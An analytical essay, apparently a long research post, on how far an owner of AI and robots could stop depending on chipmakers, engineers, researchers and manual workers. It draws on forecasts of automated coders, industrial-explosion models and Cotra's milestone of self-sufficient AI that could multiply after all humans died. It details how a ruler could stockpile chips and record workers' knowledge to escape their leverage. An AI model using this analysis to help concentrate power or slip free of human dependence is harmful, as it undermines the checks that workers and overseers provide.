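Solar power comes closest to running unattended. Panels typically lose about 0.5% of their output a year, and at that rate they would take about 45 years to fall to 80% of their original output. The electronics that convert the current for use in buildings often fail after ten to fifteen years, and the batteries that supply power at night may not last much longer. Dust and storms would reduce output somewhat before then. Since the owner can stockpile spare electronics, a solar farm with a few capable robots could probably outlast the accelerators it powers.

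A national grid is much harder to run without people. Supply has to match demand from second to second. Software does most of this balancing, but operators step in when a power station or a line fails. Trees and storms bring lines down every year. A large transformer can last forty years, but a replacement can take two years or more to arrive. Without repair crews, a grid would probably split into working and dead areas over weeks or months.

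### Robots and drones

Robots wear out mainly when they work. A factory arm with regular servicing can last more than ten years, but its gears, cables and seals need maintenance well before then. If an owner stores spare arms in a dry building, most of that wear doesn't begin until the arms are put to work.

Batteries age in storage as well as in use. A lithium-ion battery typically lasts 1,000 to 2,000 full charges before it holds less than 80% of its original energy. A humanoid robot that runs for four hours per charge and works sixteen hours a day would use four charges a day and reach that point after 8 to 16 months. A robot that works beside a power socket can do without a large battery, so battery wear is less of a problem for a data centre than for a robot army.

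Armies also lose drones to the enemy. If a reusable drone has a 5% chance of being shot down, jammed or crashed on each flight, half the fleet is gone after about 14 flights each, or one week at two flights a day. Larger aircraft also need skilled servicing between flights, and the Afghan air force struggled to keep its aircraft flying after its foreign contractors left in 2021.

Stockpiled weapons can also become obsolete as an enemy learns to counter them. If stored drones all use one kind of radio link, they may become useless within months because the enemy has learned to jam it, even though every drone still flies. A ruler who only has to police unarmed civilians faces less of this risk and could use the same fleet for years.

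### What an owner can put in a warehouse

Finished chips are among the best things to stockpile because they are small, they keep well in dry storage, and a fab can make a lifetime's supply quickly. A standard wafer holds about 60 of the largest accelerator chips. If half of them work, 100,000 chips take about 3,300 wafers, which a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month can produce in about five days. The owner also needs a supply of memory chips and plants to package everything together, but only until the order is complete.

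Kshirsagar estimates that an H100 costs roughly $30,000, so 60,000 spares would cost about $1.8 billion, less than a fifth of what Meta is spending on its El Paso data center. If the owner runs 40,000 H100s and 9% of them fail each year, the spares would last almost 17 years. The owner would also need matching stores of CPUs, network cards, pumps and power supplies to use them.

Solar panels, power electronics and robots without their batteries also keep for years, as does coal if the owner has the space. Photoresists, helium and charged batteries don't, and maintenance work and the second-by-second balancing of a grid can't be stockpiled at all. A fab depends on several of these short-lived supplies and services at once. An owner who wants independence for ten years should therefore buy chips rather than build a fab, but one who wants it for fifty needs a fab that runs without people, or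 a way to make one.

A large order gives chipmakers little warning that they are about to lose their leverage, because a fast-growing company would buy just as many chips. They regain that leverage much sooner if a rival keeps getting better chips, since the stockpile's owner can't store chips that engineers have not designed yet.

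## Engineers and researchers: knowledge handed over once and knowledge needed every day

A finished chip design is a set of files, so its owner can order more of the same chip after the designers have left. But when the fab that makes the chip produces a batch of wafers with too many dead chips, somebody has to work out which of several hundred steps went wrong, and the answer may not be in any file. The argument's third premise, that the owner no longer needs the engineers' knowledge, is easy to satisfy for designs and much harder to satisfy for the judgement that people use when something unexpected happens.

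How often an owner needs that judgement depends on how often problems arise that the written procedures don't cover. Suppose a fab meets ten such problems a month, any of which would eventually stop production. If software can solve 95% of them, the fab needs an engineer once every two months. If it can solve 99.5%, the fab needs one every twenty months. A fab that makes the same chip for years should meet fewer new problems as it records more solutions, but each new generation of chips brings new machines, materials and faults. An owner racing a rival will therefore need engineers more often than one who can keep making the same chip.

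### Tacit knowledge and the atomic bomb

The best-known study of knowledge that is hard to write down is about nuclear weapons. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, published it in 1995, and MacKenzie reprinted it in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They call knowledge explicit if people can put it into words or symbols, which anyone can then store and copy. They call it tacit if nobody has fully put it into words, and perhaps nobody can. Children, for example, don't learn to ride a bicycle from a list of instructions. An owner can pay an engineer to write down a machine's settings, but if nobody can put a skill into words, a successor may have to practise for years to acquire it.

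Building an atomic bomb seems to take more than explicit knowledge, since even a detailed description did not let the Soviet Union copy the American bomb quickly. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe the case in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their study. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory.

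The Soviet delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because a country ruined by war had to build a plutonium industry as well as a bomb. Pakistan may be a better case. According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, news reports suggest that China gave Pakistan blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and that this did little to speed up Pakistan's own programme. America's second weapons laboratory, Livermore, had all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, yet its first two tests failed. However, its designers were trying new materials and techniques, which may explain the failures as much as their inexperience does.

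MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories. The designers simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that these did not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the United States were fully experienced designers. Dennis adds that an excellent astrophysicist needs about ten years to become one, and that designers were often happy if a test came within 25% of their prediction. The designers had a reason to tell an interviewer that a machine could not do their job, but the laboratories kept paying for a decade of training per designer, which suggests that their managers believed it too.

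Another experiment suggests the opposite. In 1964 Livermore hired three new physics PhDs with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. After two and a half years they had a design that the laboratory's experts apparently found credible. But they never had to machine the plutonium or cast the explosives, and much of the tacit knowledge is in that work. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that a country could get some of the skills from civilian nuclear power, and that a crude bomb might need fewer of them.

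Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably will not stop a weapons programme, but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on. He also notes that such knowledge can be built into equipment. When biologists began copying DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands", whereas laboratories now buy a machine.

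Tacit knowledge therefore lengthens the time the owner of a power base needs to replace people who refuse to work. Four years of relearning could ruin a ruler in an arms race, but a ruler with no serious rival and a ten-year stock of chips could survive the delay.

### Moving chip production from one site to another

Chipmakers run into the same problem whenever they open a fab. In the 1980s Intel found that new plants given a proven process often produced fewer working chips than the original plant. It adopted a policy called "Copy Exactly!", under which a new plant duplicates the first one's machines, settings and even details of its pipework, unless engineers can show that a change is harmless. Engineers from the new plant also work at the old one before they start. Copying the original plant this closely let Intel reproduce details missing from the written recipe without having to identify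 them, and an owner with a working fab could do the same.

TSMC's move to Arizona was slower. In July 2023 the company postponed production at its first fab there from 2024 to 2025, saying it lacked workers with the expertise to install the equipment. It had already brought hundreds of American engineers to Taiwan for training. In October 2024 the head of its American business told an audience that early production in Phoenix yielded a slightly larger share of working chips than comparable fabs in Taiwan. TSMC had taken decades to build up its know-how and had transferred it to Arizona in a few years, but about half of the employees there had moved from Taiwan.

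A rival can also hire the people who have the knowledge. Liang Mong-song, a senior research manager, left TSMC in 2009 and later joined Samsung. TSMC sued him, and Taiwanese courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which then advanced quickly through several generations of chips. Many other engineers worked on those chips, so it is impossible to say how much of the progress was due to him. But if a few well-chosen recruits can bring most of the important knowledge with them, engineers who want to refuse to work for an owner need almost all of their most experienced colleagues to refuse too.

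### If every chipmaker vanished

No company has had to restart an advanced fab without any of the people who ran it, and Cotra and Lee disagree about how that would go. Lee guesses it would take decades because the work involves so much detail. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Cotra answered that AI could be trained on this know-how in advance, or could relearn the work by trial and error.

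Her first answer depends on whether anyone will pay to capture the knowledge in time. Lee was unsure. He said that fabs have probably automated most of their routine work, and that replacing the remaining people would save their salaries without making the fab run much faster. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, pointed out that a shortage of trained people was holding back new American fabs. Cotra added that TSMC was not expanding fast enough to meet demand for AI chips, so the profit would come from opening more fabs. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, and TSMC's troubles in Arizona support Cotra's argument.

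Collier then raised the harder problem that a fab relies on a great many suppliers, and there is less money in teaching an AI to make one obscure part. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover such work, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together from broad training. Until then, unrecorded know-how is most likely to be missing at a supplier several steps removed from the fab, and the lack of that supplier's part can still stop production.

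Her second answer can be expressed as a formula in which the time needed to relearn a process equals the number of rounds of trial and error multiplied by the length of each round. If each wafer takes three months, forty consecutive rounds would take ten years. A more intelligent system might need fewer rounds and could try many variations at once, but it could not get a wafer through the machines much faster. Engineers partly avoid this delay by testing a few steps at a time. If each test took a week, forty rounds would take about nine months.

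For Lee's estimate of decades to be right, there must therefore be many faults that show up only in finished chips and that hide one another, so that the AI has to find them one after another. A hundred such faults would take 25 years. Cotra's optimism depends on short tests catching most faults. The physics of the process determines which view is closer to the truth, and better AI helps only to a limited extent.

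An owner planning to do without engineers, however, would prepare before they left. It could record their work for years, copy a running fab instead of restarting one that had shut down, and keep a few loyal experts. Cotra's case is stronger under those conditions, while Lee's is stronger if engineers leave suddenly, or if they realise why their work is being recorded and withhold the important parts.

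Cotra wants researchers to map which tasks people and machines each do at TSMC and to track how that division changes. A more direct test would be to let AI run a production line for several months while its engineers watched, and to count how often they had to step in. Another would be to see whether a new fab could reach normal output without experienced staff on site. Intel and TSMC both send people to new fabs, so neither seems to have thought records would be enough.

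### The automated coder

A machine can learn more easily from AI researchers than from fab engineers. The researchers' code and results are already on the company's computers, many of their experiments finish within hours or days, and an AI that helps them also gets a record of their work. Their sense of which experiments are worth running, which they call taste, is the hardest thing to record and resembles the weapons designers' judgement.

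The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines a milestone for the programming part of the job, the automated coder. A company has one when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shows that by August 2026 the three forecasters disagreed widely about when this would happen.

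| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their favourite simple method extrapolates how much AI speeds programmers up. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers at leading companies were working at twice their unaided speed. He assumed that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months and that the automated coder arrives when the speed-up reaches 20 times. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The starting figure is uncertain. Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about four times in April. An earlier measurement by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI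 systems, found a gain of 4% to 20%, which METR thought was too low.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, shifted these forecasts sharply. METR had unusually deep access to the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

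Researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the speedup from the overall rate of progress. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods, so doubling it through better methods alone requires finding them two to three times as fast. This takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of twelve.

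Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded with forecasts for a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company has reached this milestone when it would rather have AI researchers and no people than the best human researchers and no AI. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. On 10 November all of them expected it in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Since programming is part of AI research, the new forecasts imply that the automated coder will probably arrive by the end of 2027 too.

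Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the update goes slightly too far and puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. A disagreement of a year or so matters little to an owner planning a power base that will take several years to build.

Passing either milestone would not by itself end the staff's leverage, because both definitions compare AI without people to people without AI. Suppose programmers and AI together produce 100 units of software a month, while the programmers alone would produce 5 and the AI alone 10. The company would rather lose the programmers than the AI, so the AI counts as an automated coder. A walkout would still cut the company's output by 90%. The programmers lose their leverage only when the AI alone can produce nearly as much as the two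 together.

Until then, automation could strengthen the staff as a group. If AI does nine-tenths of a project and people must do the rest, those people set the pace. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) mentions a study, reported by Ars Technica, in which human review took up the time that coding agents had saved. A single reviewer still has little power because colleagues can take over the queue, but all the reviewers together could stop almost everything, much as builders can do the most damage just before they finish a plant. The reviewers may then lose this power within months, once AI becomes good enough to check its own work.

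### How AI companies' staff have used their leverage

In November 2023 the staff of OpenAI showed how strong this position can be. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By the following week more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Five days after the dismissal OpenAI announced that Altman would come back, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

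Almost everyone at OpenAI was willing to leave, they had somewhere to go together, and nobody could have replaced them for years. ChatGPT would have kept running for a while without most of them, so their departure mainly threatened OpenAI's future models. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale the crisis had put in doubt. They used their leverage to restore a leader the board had tried to check, so staff power does not always work against the concentration of power. If AI had been able to do the researchers' work, the board could have let them leave, but a chief executive who controlled that AI would have had just as little reason to listen to them.

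Staff have found it harder to change what a company's technology is used for. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter protesting a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and some resigned. Google then let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. Microsoft dismissed several employees in 2025 for protests over its work for Israel's military. That September it cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit, but this followed a newspaper investigation into how the unit was using them, so the protests were only part of the reason.

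A dispute in early 2026 tested whether employees could act together across companies. The Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its contractual limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their own companies to hold to the same limits. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon anyway. After employees and outsiders criticised the agreement, the company added wording on surveillance, but its head of robotics resigned several days later. The signatories had made a request, whereas OpenAI's staff in 2023 had threatened to leave and already had an offer of jobs elsewhere.

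Researchers with scarce skills have done best when bargaining individually. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited from its rivals with pay packages, some reportedly worth more than $100 million, and OpenAI gave many of its technical staff special bonuses. An owner can easily afford such sums for a few dozen people, and each person who accepts has less reason to join a walkout.

### Why electricians may keep their leverage longer

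If machines take over thinking work first, engineers and researchers will lose their leverage while the owner still needs people to pull cables. Cotra and Lee discussed jobs such as climbing poles to replace fibre-optic lines and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. Lee expects robots to do 99% of many such tasks and to need a person on site for the rest.

If researchers walked out, the existing models would keep working, but a walkout by electricians and cooling technicians could stop the data centre within days. An individual electrician has less bargaining power than a researcher today because the United States has more than 700,000 electricians, and an owner can usually find another. Individual electricians would still be easy to replace after the researchers had gone, but a strike by all the electricians would remain dangerous for the owner.

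AI could also weaken the electricians' bargaining power before any robot replaces them. Much of their value is in knowing how to trace a fault, and an AI could pass that knowledge to a less experienced worker through a camera and an earpiece. In the earlier example, a walkout by 40 technicians cost a data centre $1 billion because finding and training replacements took a hundred days. If guided recruits could restart the cooling in ten days, the walkout would cost $100 million. An AI can tell a recruit which valve to close, but instructions alone can't give him a welder's manual skill, and a mistake with high-voltage equipment may kill him.

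How long the electricians' advantage lasts depends on what is holding robots back. Cotra thinks the main limit is their intelligence. If so, the advances that replace researchers would soon make robots useful too, and electricians would keep their advantage only until factories had built enough robots. Lee puts more weight on clumsy hands, short battery life and parts that wear out after days of use. Better software would not fix these problems, so on his view people who work with their hands could keep their bargaining power for decades after programmers lose theirs.

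## When machines can replace and multiply themselves

The argument's fourth premise is that machines can replace and expand the power base, or that its owner has no need to expand it. The owner's need to expand depends mostly on rivals. To replace and expand the power base, machines would have to do much more than maintain a data centre, because people also make the chips, turbines and robots.

### Keeping up with a rival

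The owner in the earlier example has 100,000 accelerators, needs 40,000 and loses 20% a year, which gives an endurance of 4.6 years. If a rival doubles its stock every year and the owner has to keep pace, endurance falls to just over one year under the formula for a rising requirement. One year after the chipmakers walk out, the owner has about 82,000 accelerators left and needs 80,000.

A bigger stockpile hardly helps. Doubling it adds 3.5 years when the requirement is fixed, but only nine months against this rival.

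| How often the rival doubles | Endurance of 100,000 accelerators | Accelerators needed to last ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.6 years | 296,000 |
| Every ten years | 3.4 years | 591,000 |
| Every five years | 2.7 years | 1.2 million |
| Every two years | 1.7 years | 9.5 million |
| Every year | 1.0 years | 303 million |

At $30,000 per accelerator, a ten-year stockpile would cost about $9 billion with no rival and $9 trillion with a rival that doubles every year. No owner can stockpile enough for that race, so the owner has to keep buying. To run exactly as many accelerators as the race requires, the owner would need about 52,000 new ones in the first year, 40,000 for growth and 12,000 to replace failures. Without a rival, the owner would need 8,000.

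The chipmakers have this much leverage only if the rival's chipmakers keep working. If both groups walked out together, neither side could grow and the owner would have 4.6 years again. A treaty limiting both stockpiles would have the same effect. A strike that spreads across the border might therefore harm each ruler less than a strike in that ruler's country alone.

A race between two rulers keeps workers necessary as long as people make the chips, but it also gives both a strong reason to find machines that can do the job instead.

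### From directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar describe how this could happen in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect AI to direct human workers first, then run factories in which robots have replaced those workers, and eventually build with microscopic machines (nanotechnology). They expect physical work to be automated after office work because it is more varied and leaves fewer records for AI to learn from. A company can also start millions of copies of a program almost at once, but would need years to manufacture millions of robots.

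In the first stage, manual workers wear cameras and microphones while an AI watches and advises each of them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold. They multiply three rough gains: individual workers become twice as productive, firms become three times as productive through better organisation, and the number of manual workers doubles as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over.

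The estimated gain from better organisation looks too high. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, examined the same question in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from its inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes only about a third of the spread between plants to things AI could improve, such as management. The rest reflects prices, location and measurement errors. The two estimates may define productivity differently. Even so, a crew that works ten times as fast needs ten times as much steel and concrete, which AI advice does not supply.

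Even a smaller gain would weaken skilled workers, because AI guidance would let novices replace them sooner, as it could with electricians. But the owner would need at least as many people as before, so a strike by manual workers in general would still stop production.

The second stage removes that threat as well. Davidson and Hadshar imagine a set of factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so that the whole collection can reproduce even though no single robot builds a copy of itself. They estimate how quickly it could double in two ways. First, US manufacturing produces value each year equal to about half of its physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and cheap AI labour might halve that. Second, a $100,000 humanoid that did $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months, but the cost of building new factories quickly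 would lengthen this to one or two years. After allowing for cheaper AI labour here too, they settle on about a year, compared with the six years that the world's stock of robots most recently took to double.

The third stage could bring doubling times of days or weeks. The evidence comes from biology, where fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks. Nobody has built machines that do anything similar. If people had already become unnecessary in the second stage, nanotechnology would not reduce their leverage further, though it could let one owner outgrow all the others.

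The gap between automating office work and physical work could be much longer than Davidson and Hadshar expect. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) is named after the observation that some physical skills that are easy for people are very hard to automate. In its numerical example, AI automates a cognitive task after 11.5 years and a physical task after 92. These figures assume that the physical task needs ten million times as much computing as the cognitive one and that the supply of computing grows by about 20% a year. If the supply doubled every year instead, the tasks would be automated after 3 and 27 years. The size of the gap also depends on how much computing the physical task needs, which nobody has measured.

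### Replacing losses and matching growth

Robots that help to build robots do not automatically free their owner from builders. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, give a condition for a robot population to sustain itself. Let r be the number of new robots that each existing robot helps to produce in a year, and d the share that retire. In the simplest version of their model, the population grows through its own work only if

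r / d > 1

The full version multiplies r by a factor that lets each robot become more or less productive as their number rises.

Suppose an owner has 10,000 robots and 20% of them retire each year. If the robots can build 2,000 a year, the fleet stays constant and the owner's replacement dependence for robots ends. To keep up with a rival that doubles every year, the same fleet would have to start by building about 8,900 a year. The ratio of the building rate to the retirement rate, r/d, must exceed 1 to end replacement dependence, but must reach about 4.5 to end growth dependence in this race. An owner with no rival could dismiss the people who build its robots years before an owner in a race could.

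At present r is close to zero. Zaccone and colleagues fit their model to about 10,000 humanoids in 2025 and an assumed billion in 2050, based on published projections. Human-organised industry makes all of them. If the same trend continued, there would be almost 4 billion in 2100. The world could therefore have billions of robots and still depend on people to make them.

The condition also does not show whether anybody could stop production. If robots did 99% of the work in a robot factory and people did an essential 1%, r might be very high until those people walked out, and then it would drop to zero.

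### Binder's doubling economy

The most detailed estimate of how fast automated industry could grow is in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, August 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder starts from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy ore and electricity, and aircraft makers buy aluminium. Other tables record how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out.

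An economy with only one industry is enough to show the method. Suppose that producing $1 of output a year uses up $a of materials and requires $b of equipment, of which a share d wears out each year. If robots do all the work and the owner reinvests everything, the economy grows at the rate

g = (1 − a)/b − d

With 50 cents of materials, 60 cents of equipment and 10% wear, g is 0.73 a year and output doubles in about 11 months. If people instead consumed four-fifths of what was left after paying for materials, growth would fall to less than 7% a year, and most of the investment would only replace worn-out equipment. These numbers are invented, but Binder explains today's slow growth in the same way, saying that we consume about four-fifths of what we produce because there would be nobody to operate many more factories.

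Binder looks for the mix of hundreds of industries that lets them all grow together as fast as possible. This mix contains much more machinery, metal and construction than the present economy and very few consumer goods. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the growth rate of such a mix.

The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, shows how much the result depends on each assumption. A $30,000 robot working around the clock replaces about four full-time workers, and one server with eight GPUs does the mental work of more than a hundred. The second figure is very uncertain because estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain span four orders of magnitude. But robots and computers are a small part of what the economy has to build, so this uncertainty has a limited effect on the result. Even if both cost ten times as much and factories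 ran no more hours than they do now, output would double in just over two years.

Longer working hours speed growth, while construction delays and poorer ores slow it. With all these included, and factories running as they might in a national emergency, output doubles in 1.2 years. If the economy reinvested only half its output, Binder puts the doubling time at 20 months. Binder holds technology fixed throughout, except for the AI and robots that replace workers. Redesigning production for a world without workers, for instance by leaving out offices, could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months.

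One of these improvements, a switch to cheaper equipment that wears out faster, would shorten how long the owner could hold out. Binder expects this switch because a machine that lasts thirty years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. The owner could have used the extra materials to build more machines sooner. If the owner's loss rate rose from 20% to 40%, the 4.6 years in the first example would become 2.3. An automated economy built to grow fast would therefore recover badly from a long interruption, including one caused by any people it still needed.

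Grilo comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables can show how quickly factories could reproduce if they needed no workers, but contain no evidence about when they will need none.

They may also hide bottlenecks. In the comments on Part 1, a reader argued that advanced chip production would be hard to double every year. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital, so the economy could build more fabs early enough to allow for the long delays, but conceded that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector. The tables measure inputs in dollars, and a cheap input can still be essential. In Binder's model, every industry uses inputs in fixed proportions, so an industry that runs out of one input stops, however cheap that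 input is.

### Four years of transition

The economy that could double every year does not exist yet, so *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* starts from current US industries and calculates how quickly they could change. In this calculation, machinery and metal production double within months, because the country makes little of either compared with what rapid growth would require. Energy production takes about four years to double, then about two more to double again. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year.

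The calculation assumes that AI and robots can already replace workers when the transition begins. In practice, people would have to do much of the early work while robots were scarce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also predicts that people would build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots, with AI designing the machines and managing the workers, so growth would be gradual at first. Binder expects investors to outbid one another for machinery and construction workers, and thinks factories might employ more people during the boom than before it.

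Builders would therefore have great leverage during these years, especially if two countries were racing, but every extra robot would reduce it. If workers waited until the fourth year to make demands, there would already be 20 million robots, each of which might do the work of several people.

A ruler who can force people to consume less would get through the transition faster. Suppose two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting all their output. If one reinvested everything and the other reinvested half, the first would produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that authoritarian countries could gain power over democracies this way. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether such a country could lose the race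 to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. Binder argues in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that competition makes it hard for anyone to hold back.

### The last task in twenty

Machines might learn almost every job but still fail at a few, which Binder thinks would delay growth less than people expect. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. Binder expects that somebody will probably have automated the remaining task by then too.

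The arithmetic works if each task takes the same amount of labour. Suppose 100 million people divide their time equally among twenty tasks. If machines take over nineteen, the remaining task needs only 5 million people at the original level of output. The other 95 million can move to that task as output grows.

| Output compared with the start | People needed for the last task | People in reserve |
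|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 5 million | 95 million |
| 5 times | 25 million | 75 million |
| 10 times | 50 million | 50 million |
| 20 times | 100 million | 0 |

An economy that doubled every year would reach the last row in 4.3 years, and labour would not slow its growth until then. But if the last task is essential, the people doing it could halt production at any time during those years by all walking out together.

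The workers' leverage depends on how many people are in reserve, without work. At the start, nineteen people are in reserve for every person with a job, and many would gladly replace a striker. Unless nearly all 100 million refused to work together, the owner could restart production as soon as the replacements had learned the task. By the time output has grown tenfold, only one person is in reserve for each worker. At twenty times the original output, nobody is left in reserve, and if half the workforce walks out, the owner loses half of production. So growth gradually gives workers back the leverage that automation took from them, provided nobody automates the last task first. An owner who saw this coming could stop at five times the original output and keep three people in reserve for every worker, but could not afford to stop while a rival kept growing.

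The table assumes that anybody can do the last task. If that task is electrical work, new workers would need an apprenticeship of four to five years, about as long as the growth from the first row to the last. A few thousand qualified people could then halt production while 95 million others looked for work. AI guidance might shorten the training to weeks for some jobs, and much of the dispute over tacit knowledge is about which ones.

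Location can protect workers too. Cotra and Lee discuss an AI system that needs a resource from a mine in Chile. Lee argues that somebody has to be at the mine to do the work robots can't. Unemployed people in Ohio would be little help there for the first few weeks, but a stockpile of ore at the port would help.

The share of tasks left to people also understates how many jobs would still need them. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, treat a job as a bundle of n core tasks, and assume that a machine can take over the job only when it can do all of them. If machines can do a share p of all tasks, spread at random across jobs, the share of jobs that still need a person is

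1 − pⁿ

If 95% of tasks are automated and each job has ten tasks, 40% of jobs still need a person. At 99%, about 10% do. An owner would have good reason to combine the leftover tasks from several old jobs into one. Until that happened, workers in 40% of jobs could interrupt production, even though only 5% of tasks still needed people.

Edhan and Hellman find that these remaining jobs might pay well. As machines approach full automation, total labour income can shrink towards zero while the average income per surviving job stays the same or rises, because the number of jobs also shrinks. But if as many people as before are looking for work, the model's wage for a given amount of labour still falls towards zero. The surviving jobs would make their holders rich only if something, such as a rare skill or a union, kept other workers out.

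### When could AI do without everyone?

AI systems would be self-sufficient if they and their machines could keep multiplying after every human had died. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) treats this as a milestone to forecast. Planned Obsolescence explains that robots would have to keep the power on, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the chips and put up new buildings to house them. Over longer periods, the AI would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and survive dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

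An owner of a power base does not need all of this. Someone who wants to rule for thirty years does not have to plan for the next ice age, can buy materials from other people, and may be happy to keep a few loyal technicians. Self-sufficiency would more than satisfy the fourth premise, so an owner could become practically independent of builders well before Cotra's milestone.

In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Lee put the chance of one within twenty years at less than 10%. Lee's median estimate was fifty years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

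Lee's pessimism comes from reporting on robots that worked and then spread slowly. Starship's sidewalk robots were delivering lunches at a university six years before the conversation. The technology seemed ready, and the company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's driverless cars could handle 99% of situations about ten years ago, and nobody managed to predict how long the remaining 1% would take. Even after somebody builds a humanoid as capable as a person, Lee expects another ten to twenty years before there are 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones.

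A simple projection supports Lee's figure. Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the year to September 2026. If a stock of 50,000 doubled every year, it would reach 100 million in 11 years and a billion in a little over 14. Binder's transition is much faster because investors fund the growth, diverting money and factories from the rest of the economy. Robot numbers therefore rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. The car industry already makes complicated machines in such numbers, but investors will fund robot production on that scale only once the robots are useful.

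Binder responds to Lee's doubts about robots' hands by pointing out that people have managed with much cruder tools. Operators have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook that has no sense of touch. This is good evidence that better control would let simple hands do a lot of physical work. It doesn't address Lee's other objection, that today's humanoids need repairs after days of use.

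Forecasters now expect AI to match the best AI researchers much sooner than they did in January, which strengthens Cotra's case about software. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments did rise steeply in 2026, but robots in theme parks and shops are weak evidence that humanoids can run a mine. Cotra also expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate within a couple of years of the technology being ready. That is plausible for an AI company, but less so for a mine or a regional power grid.

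### Thousands of people or millions

Cotra suggested a weaker milestone, an AI population that needed only about a thousand unskilled people, each following its instructions through an earpiece. Lee expected this kind of society to be possible at least ten years before robots could replace everyone, but thought it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra clarified that millions of bodies would do the work and only thousands of them might be human. Lee still disagreed, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered across mines, forests and cable ducts worldwide.

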